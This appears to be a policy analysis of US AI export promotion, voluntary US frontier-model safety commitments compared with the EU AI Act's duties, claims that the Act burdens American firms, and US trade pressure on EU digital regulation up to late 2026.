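| Models | AI models and systems | Owner at least 51% American-owned and controlled |
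| Security | Protection of models and systems | No supplier from a country of concern |
| Applications | Software for uses such as health care or education | No supplier from a country of concern |

Any number of companies can form a consortium, but the lead company must be American, with its main office in the United States and no foreign parent. Each proposal has to name a target country or region, but it doesn't need a buyer.

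European companies can join but can't lead. The 51% rule for models also has exceptions. An American company may include a foreign open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) if it deploys and supports the model itself and the developer isn't from a country of concern. The Commerce Department can also let a foreign "national champion" supply the models or most of the hardware, but only in a package for that company's home country. If the department decided it served the American national interest, the French developer Mistral could provide its closed models in a package for France, but not in one for Germany.

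The order lets agencies support the chosen packages with loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. Companies may also get help from American diplomats and faster review of export licences. However, the call for proposals does not guarantee a chosen consortium any of this support, an export licence or a customer.

The order also makes the secretary of state responsible for analysing foreign rules that may put American products at a disadvantage, and for helping partner countries develop "pro-innovation" regulation. The EU isn't named here either, but the AI Act is an obvious candidate for analysis.

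### What the programme had achieved by late 2026

The programme started slowly. The International Trade Administration (2025) asked for public comments in October 2025, and companies could apply from April to June 2026. The programme received 78 applications, according to the *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (International Trade Administration, 2026). *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026) reported that this was three times the number officials had expected. Officials also warned that the Commerce and State departments had too few staff for the work.

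The Commerce Department chose the first 33 consortia in mid-November 2026, almost sixteen months after Trump signed the order. By then it was calling AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, and had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one package, in which Salesforce, a business software company, offers its own cloud system, data management from Informatica, models from Salesforce and other companies, and a platform for AI agents. A second phase, open since 30 November, lets companies seek support for a single deal without offering all five layers.

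These are lists of sellers, and being listed does not mean that a company has made a sale. In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government might simply approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. That is hard to rule out, because American cloud and software companies already sell worldwide. Salesforce says its technology supported government work in more than 30 countries before it joined the programme. A better test would be whether the programme wins customers who would otherwise have bought Chinese technology, but it is too early to tell.

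In the largest recent announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed in November 2026 to allow the export of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips to Qatar (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). This doesn't settle the matter, because the administration had announced large AI deals with Gulf states before the export programme existed, so it evidently didn't need the programme to make them.

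### The European worry about dependence

Many Europeans worry that buying American AI will deepen a dependence that is already too great. In March 2025, before the export programme existed, almost a hundred European companies and organisations, including Airbus and the cloud company OVHcloud, asked the Commission to support European suppliers through public purchasing. Their concern is stronger for a full-stack package, because a customer that gets chips, models, security and applications from one group of companies has to replace several things at once to leave.

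One risk is that Washington could limit Europe's supply of advanced chips without consulting European governments, as the AI Diffusion Rule showed. The Biden administration issued the rule shortly before leaving office, and it would have capped chip exports to much of the world, including 17 of the 27 EU countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and the Commerce Department never enforced it.

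Another risk is that American law can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive, Anton Carniaux, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee French data would never be handed over without French approval, though he said this had not happened so far.

Vance made a version of the same argument in Paris, warning that countries which buy cheap technology from authoritarian governments are "chaining" themselves to a master that will seize their information infrastructure. Although an American official could fairly answer that abuse is less likely from the United States, an ally with independent courts, countries that buy American technology would be just as dependent on their supplier.

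Refusing to buy American chips would delay Europe's own AI projects, because European companies don't make chips that can replace Nvidia's for training the largest models. The EU has accepted its dependence on American hardware. In the joint trade statement of August 2025, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres.

The programme allows customers to buy only some of the layers, which can limit their dependence. A European government could run Mistral's models on American chips in a European-owned data centre. It would still rely on American hardware, but it could change its models and applications without American permission.

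## Binding or voluntary rules, the cost to American firms, and the effect of trade pressure

In 2025 the Trump administration told other governments that AI needed less regulation. In June 2026 it began asking American developers to let government experts test their most capable models before release. The administration and the EU now both treat these models as possibly dangerous, but they disagree about whether the law should require companies to address the danger.

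### Should the rules for advanced AI be binding?

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Politico had published an almost identical draft on 22 May, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary programme for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

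A developer in the programme can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to share the model with "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Public release may come much later. One purpose of this early access is to protect critical infrastructure, since a hospital or power company could use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers do. The order sets no penalty for not joining, and it states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release.

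The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities followed on 29 September, after several security incidents. One was the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, which led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. Six companies signed the commitment: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to give the responsible staff enough authority to prevent hacking by the models. They also promised outside audits and independent board committees to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

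In early December the companies accepted deadlines for these promises. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each must hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The table compares both American measures with the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk.

| Subject | AI Act | Executive Order 14409 | Joint Commitment |
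|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations of training compute; the Commission can add others | Models above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Models of the six signatories; no threshold announced |
| Telling the government | Provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold | Developer may ask whether its model is covered | No duty announced |
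| Testing | Provider must test the model, including with simulated attacks | Developer may give the government early access | Outside auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Reducing risks | Mandatory | No duty | Minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Serious incidents | Provider must report them to the AI Office | No duty | No duty announced |
| Protecting the model from theft | Mandatory | Protections for models shared with the government | No duty announced |
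| Oversight inside the company | No board committee required | No duty | Monitoring team by 31 December 2026; board committee aims to meet by 31 January 2027 |
| Penalty | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible limits on market access | None | None |

The American order covers a narrower set of risks. The NSA's test would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave expert help with biological weapons. But the order has an advantage over the European threshold because it measures what a model can do rather than the computing power used to train it. A small model that is very good at hacking could fall under the order without reaching 10²⁵ operations, whereas the Commission would have to designate it separately.

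The Joint Commitment goes further than the AI Act by calling for outside testing and a board committee. The Act does not require a board committee, and it lets providers do their own testing, although the Code of Practice expects outside evaluation in many cases. If the companies keep these promises, they will face some checks that European law alone does not require.

Supporters of binding rules doubt that companies will keep promises that cost them money. A developer that delays a model for two months of testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, so even a cautious company has a reason to hurry. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face hack. She also quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who wants legal liability and regulation because the public suffers when developers make unsafe decisions.

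Trump defends the voluntary approach by arguing that outsiders would struggle to inspect such complex models and that the companies have policed themselves well. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also sees self-regulation as a positive step but thinks it leaves questions open. A better argument for the voluntary approach is that testing methods change quickly. The NSA can revise a classified test whenever models improve, whereas the EU's compute threshold has stayed the same since 2024. Still, a government could require testing and let experts choose the tests, so this is mainly an argument against writing technical details into law.

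Some AI companies have also found that the government can intervene without formal rules. In June 2026, after the administration had imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model, executives complained to Politico that this improvised oversight was more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, reports that they wanted a formal framework. They have a commercial interest in predictable rules and would not necessarily support the AI Act. But they have a point, since Biden's order did not let officials decide when a company could release a model.

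The next year should provide better evidence on whether binding or voluntary rules work better, because the six companies have made the American promises while the AI Act applies to the models they sell in Europe. The case for binding rules would be much stronger if the AI Office found serious faults the companies' auditors had missed, or ordered repairs the companies had refused to make. The voluntary approach would look better if the auditors found the same faults first and the companies fixed them without an order. Even then, it would be hard to know whether the companies acted because of their promise to Trump or for fear of a European fine. Meta will be worth watching because it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice but joined the Joint Commitment.

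### Do the European rules treat American companies unfairly?

In the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's (ITIF) case against the AI Act, published in September 2026, Nagrath argues that the Act costs American companies the most because they supply most of the general-purpose models and many of the high-risk systems used in Europe. She cites figures on models and chatbots, as well as an industry report on AI in European health care in which 65% of the 20 main suppliers had American headquarters. She also points to Palantir, which sells software to police in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands.

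She also worries about China. She reports that more than 76% of German companies that use AI rely on American models, while 2% use DeepSeek and 1% use Qwen, both Chinese. Chinese chatbots get 0.03% of European chatbot traffic. Chinese developers therefore spend less on European compliance and can put more money into research or into markets such as Africa and Latin America.

She also complains that fines depend on worldwide turnover. In January 2025, Microsoft projected annual AI revenue of $13 billion, less than 5% of its total revenue that fiscal year. Its maximum fine under the rules for general-purpose models, about $8.5 billion, would therefore equal roughly two-thirds of that AI revenue. However, the Commission must set the actual fine in proportion to the breach.

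These figures show that the Act affects many American products, but Nagrath doesn't estimate what compliance costs, in dollars or as a share of sales. The comparison with China also leaves out what American companies gain. They have more to comply with in Europe because they sell far more there, and a Chinese company with a large share of the market would have the same duties.

The Commission usually answers American complaints by saying that its digital rules apply equally to every company operating in the EU. That is correct for the text of the AI Act. An American developer bought by a French company would keep the same duties if its models did not change. Training a model with ten times as much computing power might add several duties, whatever the developer's nationality. By the count Nagrath uses, the computing-power threshold already covers one European developer and four that are neither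 American nor European.

The fines work similarly, so a German and an American company with equal turnover face the same maximum. Among providers of general-purpose models, small companies can face a higher maximum relative to their turnover, because the limit is never below €15 million. That is 15% of turnover for a company with sales of €100 million, compared with 3% for one with sales of €100 billion. The Biden administration had worried that compliance costs would hurt small firms most, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Act mainly burdens America's largest companies.

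A law can discriminate without mentioning nationality if legislators choose a threshold that only foreigners reach. ITIF's supporters could point out that in December 2023 the Commission expected the threshold of 10²⁵ operations to cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, both American. But the rules were meant to cover the world's most capable models, and these were among them. France, Germany and Italy had argued that autumn for weaker rules on such models, partly to help European developers, but they wanted the change to apply to everyone and did not propose an exemption for European firms.

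The Act has a larger effect on American companies, but market share and model size explain most of the difference, and there is little evidence that legislators intended to discriminate. Compliance records could show whether the effect is unfair in practice. Researchers would need to compare costs as a share of European sales for American and European companies of similar size that sell similar products. After a few years, they could also check whether the Commission investigates and fines both groups equally for similar breaches. If American companies paid more in these comparisons, ITIF would have a much better case that the Act is unfair to them.

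### Has trade pressure changed EU law?

The trade statement of 21 August 2025 gave Washington an opening to press its complaints about the EU's digital laws. The United States agreed to cap tariffs on most European goods at 15%, and both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not charge network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for the traffic they create. The statement did not name the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) or the Digital Services Act (DSA), and the Commission maintained that its digital laws were not part of the deal.

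The truce did not last long. Fortnam (2025) reported in *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines* that Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation on 5 September 2025, the same day the Commission fined Google about $3.5 billion under its general competition rules. That December, the US Trade Representative's office (USTR) named European companies that had enjoyed free access to the American market, including SAP and the AI developer Mistral. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* quotes USTR's warning that American law allows "fees or restrictions on foreign services".

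In April 2026 Trade Representative Jamieson Greer confirmed discussions with the Commission about the DMA, which he said were happening "really for the first time ever", according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). In late June, just after the EU had ratified the trade deal, Trump threatened 100% tariffs on countries that tax the revenue of American digital companies (Stan, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, 2026). In Europe, national governments levy those taxes, so the Commission could not have removed them itself.

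On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA for favouring its own services in its search engine and app store. Greer's office said the decision put the trade deal at risk, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026). The next day Trump announced a trade investigation, predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said the fines on American companies would be "entirely reversed". His threat was plausible because, on the day of the fine, the White House had announced Section 301 tariffs on more than 60 countries over forced labour. *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) explains that these tariffs replaced temporary ones he had introduced after the Supreme Court struck down his biggest tariffs.

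The investigation into EU digital rules may never have formally begun. Under the Trade Act, the Trade Representative has to publish a decision to open a case and ask the foreign government for consultations. Trump wrote that his social media post should serve as notice, but a post does not complete those steps. On the day of the announcement, ITIF's *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026) referred both to "plans to initiate" an investigation and to an administration that "is initiating" one. As of May 2026, USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* listed no case about the DMA, the DSA or the AI Act.

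The EU was already a target of a separate Section 301 investigation into whether its factories produce more than the market needs. In March 2026, the USTR opened that investigation and similar ones into other economies, and asked the EU for consultations. In November, the USTR (2026) ruled against 14 economies in these cases. The cases concern manufacturing, so they are not evidence that the USTR had opened the digital case.

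The digital investigation, as Trump announced it, does not cover the AI Act. He complained about fines on companies such as Google and Apple. The lawmakers who had just urged him to act wanted an investigation of the DMA and the DSA, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*. A formal notice could add the AI Act, because these investigations can be broad. The one on Brazil, opened in July 2025, covers digital trade, ethanol and illegal deforestation.

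In October 2026 Washington again warned that it would not lower tariffs on European steel and other goods unless the EU softened enforcement of the DMA. The Commission passed the warning on to member governments, according to a POLITICO report quoted by Penfrat (2026). Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026) reported that by 1 December the trade deal was under strain and steel tariffs stood at 50%.

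The threats did not stop the Commission from fining Google in July. They may have influenced the amount, but the public evidence doesn't show whether they did. The fine was about 0.25% of the $403 billion in revenue that Google's parent, Alphabet, reported for the previous year, and the DMA allows up to 10%. The fine could also be small because the Commission thought the breach was less serious.

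### What caused the Digital Omnibus?

The AI Act changed, and the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus only three months after the trade statement. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that a senior EU official had said the Commission was "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the law. American pressure may therefore have brought the proposal forward or made it easier to defend inside the Commission.

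But Europeans had their own reasons to loosen or delay the rules, some of which predated Trump's return to office. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that complicated digital rules were holding back European companies. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The European standards bodies were also late in producing their standards. Without them, a company selling a high-risk system would have had to work out for itself how to meet the legal requirements.

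However, American technology companies also lobby in Brussels and sell high-risk systems in Europe, so they too benefit from the delay. It is more useful to compare what the American government wanted with what the EU changed. Washington had opposed the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, but the Omnibus did not delay the duties behind the code. It delayed the high-risk rules, which depended on the missing standards, and moved industrial machinery out of the main high-risk regime, as European manufacturers had wanted. It also added two bans, which a concession to a government that wants less regulation would be unlikely to include.

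The European causes are enough to explain the Omnibus, and the late standards would probably have forced some delay even if Kamala Harris had won the 2024 election. American pressure was probably a smaller influence. Records of the Commission's meetings with American officials, and drafts from before and after those meetings, could show whether any provision changed because American officials requested it. If the delays were already in the drafts before the Americans asked for them, the case for American influence would be weak.

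Pressure may have more effect on how the EU enforces its laws than on the laws themselves. An amendment needs the Parliament and the Council, but the Commission alone decides whether to open a case against OpenAI or Google under the rules for general-purpose models, and how much to fine them. It could delay a case for months without explaining why. The October warning was about this kind of decision under the DMA. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, so its record is still too short to tell whether it treats American companies more gently when a tariff threat is pending.
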